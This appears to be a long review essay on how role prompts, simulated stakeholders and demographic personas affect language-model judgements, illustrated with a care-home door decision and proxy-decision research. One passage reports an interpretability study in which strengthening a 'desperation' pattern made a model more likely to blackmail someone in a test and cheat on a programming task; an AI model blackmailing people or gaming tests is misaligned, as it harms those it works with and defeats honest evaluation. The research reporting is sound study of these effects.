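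The researchers call the direction of this difference the Assistant Axis. If **a** is the average activation for the Assistant and **r** is the average across the other roles, the axis is **v** = **a** − **r**. The position of an answer with activation **h** is (**h** · **v**) / |**v**|, and a higher number means the model is closer to its Assistant character. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the activations along it while the model was writing. Pushing away from the Assistant made the models more likely to identify as someone else. Some prompts have a similar effect, and the model can also drift away from the Assistant during certain ordinary conversations.

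If the Assistant habitually weighs both sides, a model may do this less as it moves away from the Assistant. That would explain how a role could change a model's decision without giving it anything new to consider. But the study didn't measure how models decide disputes between stakeholders, and "you are the resident's daughter" might move a model only slightly, since a worried relative is a much more ordinary character than a ghost.

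A role's distance from the Assistant is also different from its partiality. The narrator and the opponent in a dispute could be equally far from the Assistant and still give opposite verdicts. To show that distance and partiality are related, an experimenter would have to give several stakeholder roles the same list of considerations and check whether the roles further from the Assistant give more partial verdicts.

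Emotion is another possible influence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions such as fear or desperation. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion and recorded the activations that the stories had in common. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve.

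According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits, so it may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. If so, a model playing a frightened daughter could make a more fearful decision, even if it listed the same reasons as before.

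This is only a possibility for ordinary stakeholder prompts, because the researchers changed the activations directly and a role instruction may produce a much weaker pattern. The patterns also represent emotions in general, including those of characters in a story. When a prompt says that the daughter is terrified, a model answering as an observer might therefore activate the same pattern as a model playing her. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter would have to measure the pattern under both instructions and then suppress it to see whether the verdicts became more alike. The results also do not show whether the model feels anything.

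### Hearing every party

The simplest remedy is to have the model answer in each stakeholder's role in turn, so that no single party's interests dominate the text it reads. The operator can then see the partiality in how much the verdict changes between roles. If the verdict is the same in every role, the decision probably doesn't depend on whose side the model took, but if the verdicts differ, the operator still needs a way to decide.

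An average score depends heavily on which roles are included. Suppose each role scores the garden door from 1 (keep it locked) to 5 (open it now). The resident gives a 5, the daughter a 1 and the caretaker a 2, so the average is 8 / 3 ≈ 2.7. Adding the daughter's brother, who also gives a 1, lowers the average to 9 / 4 = 2.25, even though the resident's interest in going out hasn't changed.

Letting the roles debate creates a different problem, because the result can depend partly on traits that have nothing to do with who is right. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, pairs of personas that disagreed about a dispute debated it for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. When a pair did agree, personas low in openness or agreeableness were more likely to have kept their original answer.

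The models also became more confident whether or not they changed their answers. Across the age groups, the probability that a model assigned to its chosen score rose from roughly 75 per cent to 99 per cent. An operator shouldn't treat that confidence as evidence, because the models had received no new facts about the dispute.

### Returning to the observer's position

After answering in each role, the model can drop the roles and decide as itself. This follows Smith's advice to judge from neither party's place, and the neutral persona in Chen and colleagues' method suggests that doing so can help. A new run is better for this step because, in the same conversation, the model would be continuing a text in which it has just argued as the daughter, and it might go on defending her. In a new run, her statement is one of several documents.

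No experiment discussed here measures how much partiality remains after a model drops a role. The closest evidence comes from *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which examines models that judge an act wrong but choose it anyway when the scenario pushes them towards it. Before acting, the models either reflected on what was at stake or did an unrelated task of the same length. Llama-3.1 chose the wrong act about 30 per cent as often after reflection as after the unrelated task. OLMo-3 chose it 72 per cent as often, though it usually hit the length limit before it finished reflecting.

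Reflection moved both models closer to their own judgement. But it worked almost equally well without the pressure, with figures of 32 and 73 per cent, so it seems to have made the models more careful in general rather than cancelling the pressure. Returning to the observer's position could similarly make a model more cautious while leaving it biased towards the last person it played. An operator can check for this by running the observer several times with the statements in a different order each time.

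A model answering as an observer has its own bias too. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, GPT-4o blamed the narrator more than people did, even when prompted to be impartial. Dropping the role can remove only the partiality that the role added.

### Keeping the verdict apart from the reasons

An operator can also give the observer a role's reasons without its conclusion. The simulated daughter might write, "He fell in the spring, nobody is free to walk with him, and you must keep that door shut." The observer would receive the claims about the fall and the staffing, each with a note on whether the care records confirm it, but not the instruction to keep the door shut. This prevents the observer from copying a conclusion that came from the choice of role.

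The reasons a role gives can still be one-sided. A simulated daughter may mention the fall in the spring and leave out forty safe walks. The operator could therefore ask every role to add the strongest fact against its own position, and have the observer check whether each claim would still matter if someone else had made it, as the fall would.

Having the observer give its reasons before its verdict may also help. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reversed the usual order so that the explanation came first, models blamed both sides or neither in 20.5 per cent of cases, up from 15.2 per cent. But the disputes had no agreed answers, so this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Reversing the order changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unaltered stories, so an operator should use the same order throughout any comparison.

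The verdict can still be useful if the operator labels it as a prediction of what the daughter would say. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* gives a reason to keep that prediction separate from a judgement of what is right. The values in the models' reasoning changed with the question they were answering, and the weight they gave to loyalty changed consistently across models. If the model predicts that the daughter will object, the home can phone her before opening the door, but the prediction doesn't show whether her objection is a good one.

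The resident's verdict is harder to separate from his wish. He wants to go outside, and because the decision is about his own morning, his wanting to is a reason to open the door. An operator who removed every verdict from the statements would also remove this wish. The observer should therefore receive it as a fact about what he wants, provided that it comes from him. If it comes only from a model playing him, it is a guess, and someone should ask him.

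## How closely simulated viewpoints match those of real people

A model that describes what the daughter thinks may be estimating the average view of relatives in her position, the spread of views among them, or her own view. Suppose ten relatives, including the daughter, rate a plan to keep the garden door locked until seven, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). If all ten answer 3, the average is 3. If five answer 1 and five answer 5, the average is also 3, but the relatives are sharply divided. In that case, even the average and spread together don't show which rating the daughter gave.

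*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested models on all three targets with data from four earlier studies. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 read a long description of each of 1,728 people, based on their earlier survey answers, and predicted that person's answers to new questions from a pool of 133. Questions with higher average answers among people generally had higher average predictions too (a correlation of 0.77), but the model's answers to a typical question were only 63 per cent as spread out as people's. After the researchers subtracted each question's average, the predictions explained 4.4 per cent of the remaining variation. In the other three datasets, the share explained ranged from 1.8 to 10.8 per cent.

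A model can seem to predict individuals' answers well when it has captured only the average. Many people answer fairly close to the average, so predicting the average for everybody gives a small error. In all four datasets, this crude method was more accurate than the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison favours the crude method because it used other people's real answers to the same questions, which the model didn't have. Researchers often overlook the problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used such model predictions and found that 35 had checked only the averages.

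### Estimating a group's average

Models do best on the first target. When a person and a model both try to predict a group's average judgement, Amin and colleagues treat them as estimating the same unknown number. If someone collects k estimates and averages them, the expected squared error is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, or the average error of the estimates. V is the variance, which measures how much single estimates scatter around their average. γ is the correlation between the estimators' errors, and is 0 if those errors are unrelated. Only the last term shrinks as k grows, so collecting more estimates reduces the error from scatter but can't remove a mistake that all the estimators share.

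Suppose 60 per cent of relatives object to locking the door, and an operator estimates that share by asking one relative at random, recording 1 for an objection and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, because it would average 0.6 over many relatives, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model with a bias of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected squared error of 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.065. Averaging the answers of three independent relatives reduces the error to 0.24 / 3 = 0.08, and averaging four reduces it to 0.06, so it takes about four relatives to match the accuracy of one model estimate.

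Matching the accuracy of a four-person sample is a low standard. A model with that bias would typically answer 35 or 85 per cent, and an answer of 35 per cent would wrongly make objectors a minority. Four randomly chosen relatives would include at least three objectors only 48 per cent of the time. Running the model a hundred times would remove at most the 0.0025 of error that comes from variation between runs, whereas asking 24 relatives would reduce the total error to 0.01.

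Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people said whether they found each comment toxic. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of each group would call it toxic. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate. The people estimating tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, another sign that people are poor at judging what others think. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

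A model's estimates can be consistent without being accurate. Amin and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 3 12B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After training, the model gave nearly the same percentage every time (variance fell from about 0.033 to 0.001), but its estimates were further from the truth on average (average bias grew from 0.009 to 0.098).

### Why reasoning can make an estimate worse

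Amin and colleagues found that reasoning first did not reliably improve models' estimates of how many people would object to a comment, and sometimes made them much worse. In the reasoning they inspected, models tended to switch from estimating this number to judging whether the comment met the definition of toxic, which the researchers call criterion drift.

Reasoning tended to lower the models' estimates of how many people in a group would call a comment toxic. This helped models that had started too high, such as Qwen3 8B, whose estimates averaged 79 per cent without reasoning when the true average was 63. The larger Qwen3 32B started at 61 per cent, and reasoning moved its average further from the true one. For a comment saying that men are trash, it reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42 per cent of them would call the comment toxic, when the real figure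 was 89 per cent.

The same thing could happen with the garden door. A model asked what share of relatives would want it locked might give a low figure on the grounds that nobody should confine an adult without good cause. That argument is about what relatives ought to want, and frightened relatives may not accept it. An operator could ask for the percentage in one run and the ethical argument in another, then check a few percentages against real answers.

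### Small groups and differences between groups

The favourable result may not extend to small groups. Amin and colleagues also had 16 models estimate how people would judge the safety of chatbot conversations, using data with over 100 human ratings for each conversation. The error grew for every model as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Some of this increase could be noise, because narrower groups have fewer raters, which makes their true average harder to establish. But several models were more accurate for young men without education beyond high school than for young people in general, perhaps because their training text contained more about those men.

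A model may predict a group's ratings with little error just by identifying comments that almost everyone dislikes, without capturing anything specific to the group. The researchers therefore checked whether the models could predict, comment by comment, how far two groups' ratings would differ. The correlations between predicted and real differences were all weak. For women and men, the correlation was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people estimating their own group's views. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for human estimates, but only 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort.

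Amin and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to moral or policy judgements, where opinions are more contested. The door system would estimate this kind of judgement for a group with few members who can describe their views in writing. One of its estimates should not be assumed to be worth four residents' answers.

### Answering as a member of the group

An operator might tell the model to answer as a member of the group instead of asking it for a percentage. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models. The models rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness, all on five-point scales. The comparison data came from 971 people who had rated 7,210 texts. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with a particular group's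 ratings. They did this once without a profile and once with a line assigning the model one or two of the group's traits (gender, age, race or education).

Without a profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people. Among the 12 models trained as assistants, adding profiles improved the average match with real people's ratings for five, worsened it for five and left it about the same for two. But when these models rated offensiveness as a Black person, their answers were further from Black people's real ratings than when they had no profile. The difference was equivalent to moving about 30 per cent of the answers one more step away on the five-point scale.

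The next table shows how much some groups' average ratings actually differed from the overall average, and how far the profile shifted the assistant models' ratings. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judgement | Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
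| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, but their profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings barely differed from everyone else's, yet the models simulated them as more easily offended. Asian raters judged the emails less polite than the average rater did, but their profile shifted the models' ratings toward more polite.

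A profile can also bring a model closer to a group for the wrong reason. Without a profile, the models gave the emails an average politeness rating of 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people. Profiles tended to raise the models' ratings, which improved the match even when the named group gave lower ratings than the average person.

These comparisons are limited because each text had only about six ratings, and any one group might have contributed very few of them. But the pattern held when the researchers controlled for this. Versions of the same models without assistant training moved closer to every group when given a profile, so assistant training is a likely cause of the problem.

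Amin's models estimated a percentage, while Occhipinti's answered as a member of the group. This may explain much of the difference between their results. In a test of where people first click on a screen, *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that simulating participants one at a time usually matched the real results less closely than a single prompt about the whole population. This is further evidence for asking for a percentage, although no study here compares the two methods on a moral decision.

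### When demographic details help

Some demographic prompts improve predictions. Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, told eight models to imagine how they would feel about a social media post if they were a person of a given race and gender. The models usually predicted that group's judgements better with this prompt than with one that had no persona. However, the persona made little difference for Black women and Native men, and made predictions worse for Hispanic women.

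Atil and colleagues found that the persona made models call fewer posts offensive. Of the posts they rated, Hispanic women had called 65 per cent offensive, the highest share of any group, so a general shift towards leniency would reduce the accuracy of predictions for them most. In Occhipinti's study, profiles mostly made the assistant models rate comments as more offensive. In both studies, whether a persona helped seems to have depended partly on whether the model already overestimated or underestimated offensiveness.

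Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, added individual raters' demographic details to prompts for three older models and tested them on two sets of posts. In five of the six comparisons, the models became worse at identifying which posts a rater found hateful or offensive. Small language models first trained on raters' actual judgements improved by 0.5 to 7.5 points on a 100-point scale when given the same details.

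*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reports a larger benefit from combining details such as education, politics and age. On hate speech, the paper's trained model scored 0.73 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A model that learned each rater's habits without demographic details scored 0.61. The second model needs many ratings from each person, and most people had given few, so the comparison probably overstates how much the demographic details helped.

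A person's background gives some information about their judgements, but a model has to learn how the two are related from real people's answers. An operator who writes "you are an elderly man with dementia" gives the model a background but none of the answers it would need to learn this.

### Simulated patients

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, studied a task closer to the care home case. They asked 99 people online to imagine they were patients and to read three of four hospital discharge summaries, which explain a patient's medicines and follow-up care. After each summary, participants answered eight questions about facts, such as the diagnosis, and two about how clear or difficult they found the text. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions in the role of patients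 with a stated age, gender, ethnicity and education.

For each question, the researchers counted how many answer options separated the model's most common answer from the matching human group's. They also randomly split each human group in half and compared the halves to show how much people in the same group differ.

| Group | Questions | Models' distance from people | Distance between two halves of the human group |
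|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | Facts | 0.66 to 0.91 | 0.44 |
| More education | Facts | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Less education | Clarity and difficulty | 1.13 to 1.63 | 0.38 |
| More education | Clarity and difficulty | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.65 |

The models were better at predicting which facts people would report than how the text would seem to them. All four models matched the more educated group better on facts. This is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because the gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.19, where 0.03 corresponds to one step on one of the 32 questions, and the less educated participants agreed less with one another. On clarity and difficulty, Sonnet 4.5 matched the less educated group much worse than the more educated group, with a gap of 0.88, while GPT-5.2 matched the less educated group slightly better.

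More worryingly, in a follow-up test on a long and difficult summary, people chose the third or fourth option in 23 per cent of their answers about its clarity and difficulty, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never chose either. Having the models explain their reasoning first brought Sonnet 4.5 much closer to people on factual questions about another summary, but it didn't lead either model to choose the third or fourth option on questions about clarity and difficulty.

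The participants were not real patients, and only one was 65 or older, so the study shows how well models match people who are themselves imagining being patients. Still, a hospital that tested its leaflets on these simulated patients would miss the less common answers. If those answers came from readers who struggled with the leaflets, the hospital would be missing the people most likely to take the wrong dose.

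### Flattening and caricature

Flattening is presenting a varied group as if its members thought alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson looked for it in free-text answers instead of multiple-choice ones in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024). They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability, and told four models from 2023 to answer as someone with each identity. The questions included what it is like to have that identity in American society and what they think about immigration.

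Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and on almost every measure. The researchers sorted the answers into five categories, and those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of them across 100 attempts. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants also described complications that this standard account leaves out, such as using more than one set of pronouns.

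Wang and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to training that rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's most common answer over its rarer ones. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output made the wording more varied, but the text became nonsensical before the opinions in it were as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, then compared the models' answers with these imitations and with members' own answers. On what it is like to be a person with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4, for example, made a blind person's opinion on immigration depend on not being able to see pictures of the border. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. They suggest that it happens because training text rarely includes its author's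 identity, so a sighted person may well have written a passage that mentions blindness. They found no such effect in labeling toxic messages or rephrasing text positively, where people's answers differed little by identity. Using a name typical of a group instead of a label often helped for Black men and women, but less so for White men and women.

Caricature is exaggerating how a group differs from others, as Occhipinti's models did with Black raters. A model can caricature a group and flatten it at the same time, making its members too alike and the whole group too different from everyone else. Models can also understate the differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that groups with very different real views, including on moral questions, often received very similar simulated ones. Because models seem to err in both directions,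 an operator can't correct for caricature just by making every persona less distinctive.

Later work has tried to restore the missing variety. One method chooses a set of personas whose personality traits match those of a real population, but *Mind the Gaps* (2026) argues that this fixes neither flattening nor misportrayal. A simulated population can have the right mix of personalities and still contain blind people who all talk about their blindness. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) recommends having the model estimate the range of opinion before assigning opinions to simulated people. This is a sensible response to the lack of variety, but assigning the opinions to the right people is a separate problem.

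*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) considers the objection that some flattening is necessary because no simulation can represent every difference between people. The same is true of any summary, and whether this matters depends on which differences are left out. For example, a simulation of care home residents can more safely omit their tastes in music than their fear of locked doors.

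### Predicting one person

A model might fail to predict individuals' answers because people answer partly at random. Ahn and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. They found that 61 per cent of the variation in answers around each question's average was stable between the two occasions. The model's predictions explained only 5.3 per cent of the variation, so most of what it missed was stable rather than random.

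Nearly nine tenths of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone is relaxed about most risks but very afraid of dogs, rather than due to general tendencies such as giving everything high ratings. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation from a description of the person, compared with 58 per cent for the person's own earlier answer to the same question.

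Longer descriptions of each person helped only a little. On the 133 questions, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1 per cent with no description to 2.2 per cent with demographic details and 4.4 per cent with the full survey record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Training GPT-4.1 further on people's answers made the simulated population look more realistic as a whole, widening the spread of its answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But its members resembled the real individuals less, with the trained model recovering less than half as much of the variation specific to each question as before.

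This suggests that the resident's age, former job and personality would give the system little help in predicting how he reacts to a locked door. A care note about what he did at the door last week would probably help more. The advantage may be smaller than in the survey, because dementia can change his reactions from one week to the next.

### How each error affects a decision

An error in a simulated average matters most when the average is used to set a general rule. If the home bases its door policy partly on what relatives want, estimating that 35 per cent favour a policy when 60 per cent do could reverse the choice. The home can easily find such an error by asking a few dozen relatives. Even an accurate simulated estimate would not amount to the relatives' consent, since nobody would have asked them.

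When a simulation understates how much people differ, the error is harder to notice because the average may be right. Suppose a rule would make twenty residents wait until seven, and their distress on a scale from 0 to 10 would be 1 for eighteen of them and 9 for the other two. The average is (18 × 1 + 2 × 9) / 20 = 1.8. A simulation might produce the same average with twenty residents who all report 1 or 2, and the rule would look harmless. The simulation would omit the two residents the rule would hurt badly, who are the strongest reason to change it.

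Caricature can make a decision too protective. A model told only that the resident has dementia may portray him as confused and frightened, and keep the door locked even though he walks safely to the bench and back every morning. Misportrayal is a subtler problem. Relatives and professionals have probably written far more about dementia than people who have it, so a simulated resident may express his family's worries as his own. If the door system also simulates his daughter, it could count her fear twice and ignore his wish to go outside.

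All these errors put an atypical person at risk, and a model that is right about most residents may make the staff less inclined to check on him. The operator can partly guard against this by asking what share of residents would be severely distressed and which signs would identify them, rather than how a typical resident would feel. The percentage may be too low, since models tend to leave out rare answers, but the signs are still useful. If one sign is panic when a door handle doesn't move, the caretaker can look for that in the care notes and watch what this man does at the door.

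## The caretaker's viewpoint and the person cared for

The caretaker has to be at the garden door to see how the resident reacts there. When the caretaker is busy with someone else, an operator might tell the door system to "imagine the caretaker's perspective". This instruction has at least three meanings, and each can support a different decision.

| Meaning | What the model considers | Decision it could support |
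|---|---|---|
| The caretaker as a stakeholder | Her workload, her own safety and who would answer for a fall | Keep the door locked until she has finished |
| The caretaker as a proxy | What the resident would choose, in the judgement of someone who knows him | Open the door, because he always walks to the bench and comes back |
| Caring as an attitude | What he needs now and how he responds | Keep the door locked for now and call her to see how he is |

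The caretaker is a stakeholder whose interests count even when they conflict with the resident's, and simulation may help people notice those interests. In *A Day in Their Shoes*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 100 people play through a working day in a text story that GPT-4o wrote as they made choices. A quarter played caregivers, and the rest played janitors, firefighters or police officers. Participants reported understanding the jobs better afterwards, but no group simply read about the work, which might have helped as much. Some participants said the stories lacked detail and reinforced stereotypes. The door system would do better to check the staff rota than to simulate how busy this caretaker is.

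The other two meanings are about the resident. They raise the questions of how well anyone can speak for him and whether a caring attitude leads to better decisions.

### How often human proxies are right

A proxy speaks or decides for someone who cannot. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for doing so. Under substituted judgment, the proxy makes the choice the patient would have made if able. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what would most promote the patient's well-being, which still depends partly on the patient's preferences.

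Because an unconscious patient cannot confirm a proxy's judgment, researchers usually test proxies with people who can still make their own decisions. These people say what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, and their proxies predict the answers. A 2006 review of these experiments by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler covered 16 studies, 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The proxies were right 68 per cent of the time, as *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports. Proxies chosen by the patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

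Results for dementia and similar conditions are close to this. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares, the median accuracy was 71 per cent, ranging from 33 to 100. In one of them, proxies who had listened to the patient discuss their values predicted better than those who had not. But *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, cites research in which such conversations seemed only to make proxies less likely to answer "I don't know".

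These percentages can make proxies look more accurate than they are when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and proxies about treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, 195 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug and 195 proxies predicted that they would, and the pairs agreed in 96 per cent of cases. Matching patients with proxies at random would produce agreement in 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The proxies identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

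Proxies make some errors because they partly answer for themselves. The partners in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow the other person's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. The study suggests that differences in attitudes to risk may explain some of the errors. In dementia care, relatives and staff tend to rate a person's quality of life lower than the person does. Either rating may be wrong, since someone with dementia may be unaware of some losses. But a proxy who underestimates how much the resident enjoys his mornings may give his walk too little weight.

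Even a proxy who remembered every conversation with a patient would sometimes be wrong about what the patient wants. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

### Simulating the proxy

A model that imagines the caretaker as a proxy has to predict what she would say, and she is herself predicting what the resident wants. Suppose she would be right about a yes-or-no choice 70 per cent of the time, and the model would be right about her answer 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model is right about the resident in

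0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

or 62 per cent of cases. The second term covers the cases in which two mistakes cancel out.

The real loss may be greater, because the imagined caretaker has never watched the resident. The model could predict his choice directly from the care notes, and imagining a caretaker first mainly adds her likely caution to the prediction. Imagining her might still remind the model of something caretakers notice, such as whether he has his shoes on, but the model should then look for that fact in the notes or ask the real caretaker.

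### Predicting the patient directly

An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use public surveys about imagined illnesses to infer a patient's wishes from the answers of people of similar age, gender and circumstances. Critics objected that this respects a demographic group more than a person. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*.

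The P4 would be a language model trained further on text by or about one patient. The text could include health records, emails, answers to questionnaires about treatment, or choices in experiments that make people trade one value against another. If the patient had already lost the ability to decide, relatives could add what they knew. The developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history by repeating them more often in training. The P4 would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to decide, and how strong and certain those preferences were.

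The opening case concerns a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most women her age would refuse it, while her own writing suggested she would accept it.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers, one by one, more than a dozen published replies to the proposal. The bioethicists Starke and Jox objected that respecting patients requires understanding their reasons, which a model cannot do. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment is useful even if nobody knows why. They add that a P4 could point to evidence, such as a 1990 email in which he said he would never want to live unable to communicate. That reply works if the email is real and someone reads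 it, because a model can also produce a plausible reason that had no influence on its prediction.

Starke and Jox also warned that the model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that experiments can settle. The problem is serious because simulated members of a group already tend to resemble one another too closely, and patients with unusual wishes could be harmed most.

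Another objection is that social media posts show how people want to look. Earp and colleagues accept this, but note that people also present themselves favourably when they fill in formal care plans. They add that patients could exclude any source they chose. To protect privacy, a hospital could run the model on its own computers.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the P4 is unnecessary when there is relevant evidence about the individual and unhelpful when there is not. If a patient has written down what they want, a relative or a search tool can find it. If the patient has left only holiday photographs and shopping lists, further training on them may not help the model predict whether the patient would want a ventilator. The case for the P4 is strongest between these extremes, when many weak clues point the same way and nobody has time to read them all. Experiments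 are needed to test whether a model can combine such clues better than a relative can.

### What the tests show so far

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested simpler predictors on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. One used demographic data, one used the kind of information found in health records, and one added richer personal preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation better than the person's partner did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Starke and Jox, who had criticised the P4, helped build the predictors. The result is encouraging for patients without a proxy, but none of the predictors was a language model trained on a person's own writing.

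In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a system closer to a personal proxy. Fifteen people aged 40 or over entered their preferences into the system, which was built on GPT-4o, and considered whether they would want resuscitation in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the system on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7 per cent). This is well above the usual figure for human proxies, but the participants had told the system what mattered to them during the same session, whereas a relative may rely on a conversation from years ago. Six of the fifteen could not name anyone they trusted as a proxy, so their alternative might be a stranger.

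Two other experiments tested whether GPT-4 could infer a person's preferences from earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave the model 28 choices by each of 50 synthetic cancer patients, and it predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices. With only five examples, it was right 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues later tested it on 605 synthetic kidney patients, and accuracy reached 80 per cent with five examples. The researchers generated both sets of patients from real people's answers, and real patients may be less consistent.

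*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving language models examples of a person's choices did little or nothing to systematically improve their predictions of that person's moral preferences. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples from each person was right about 82 per cent of the time when people had to choose one option, so the examples contained the necessary information and the language models failed to use it. A developer should therefore compare any P4 with a simple statistical method as well as with relatives.

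None of these tests involved patients who had already lost the ability to decide. They also leave open who should make the final decision. Of the 26 experienced proxies in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using a predictor, but many thought proxies should decide how to use it. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. A P4 could also help people while they can still decide. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a version in development, describes a "patient co-pilot" that shows which values drive a recommendation and where they conflict. Patients could correct that system themselves, which they could not do after losing the ability to decide.

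### Caring as an instruction

An operator can also tell the model to be caring instead of asking it what a caretaker would say. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes such an instruction, based on Noddings's care ethics. It tells the model to attend to concrete relationships and dependencies, to put vulnerable people's needs before abstract concerns, and not to rely on total welfare or universal rules. The instruction leaves out the response of the person cared for, though Noddings considered caring incomplete without it.

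GPT-4.1 mini judged 657 moral dilemmas as this care ethicist and as four other ethicists. Each dilemma came in two versions that swapped what would happen if the decision-maker did nothing. Lee and colleagues counted two ethicists as in conflict only if each stuck to one outcome across both versions and the two outcomes were opposed. The care ethicist conflicted with the utilitarian in 128 dilemmas, with the deontologist in 75, with the virtue ethicist in 53 and in 48 with the contractualist, who looks for a choice that nobody could reasonably reject.

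The care instruction can therefore lead to different choices from other ethical instructions, most often from a utilitarian one. But the experiment does not show whether it changes the model's ordinary answers, because Lee and colleagues used the ethicists only to find difficult cases. They then tested other models on the 218 dilemmas with a conflict, without giving those models an ethicist's role.

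That test measured omission bias, a preference for doing nothing regardless of the consequences, and this bias matters for a locked door. In one version of the care-home case, the door stays locked unless the system opens it, and in the other it unlocks at six unless the system stops it. A system that does nothing in both versions keeps the resident inside in the first and lets him out in the second, so it is following the default instead of judging what is good for him.

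Eight models showed this bias in an average of 30 per cent of dilemmas. Reasoning step by step reduced the figure to 14 per cent, and stating a moral principle first reduced it to 21 per cent. It rose to 57 per cent when the models gave a tentative answer and then imagined the situation with the default reversed. The first two methods also made models more likely to intervene in both versions, so part of the improvement came from replacing one bias with another. To test the effect of a caring attitude, an operator could run both versions of the door case with the care instruction and at baseline.

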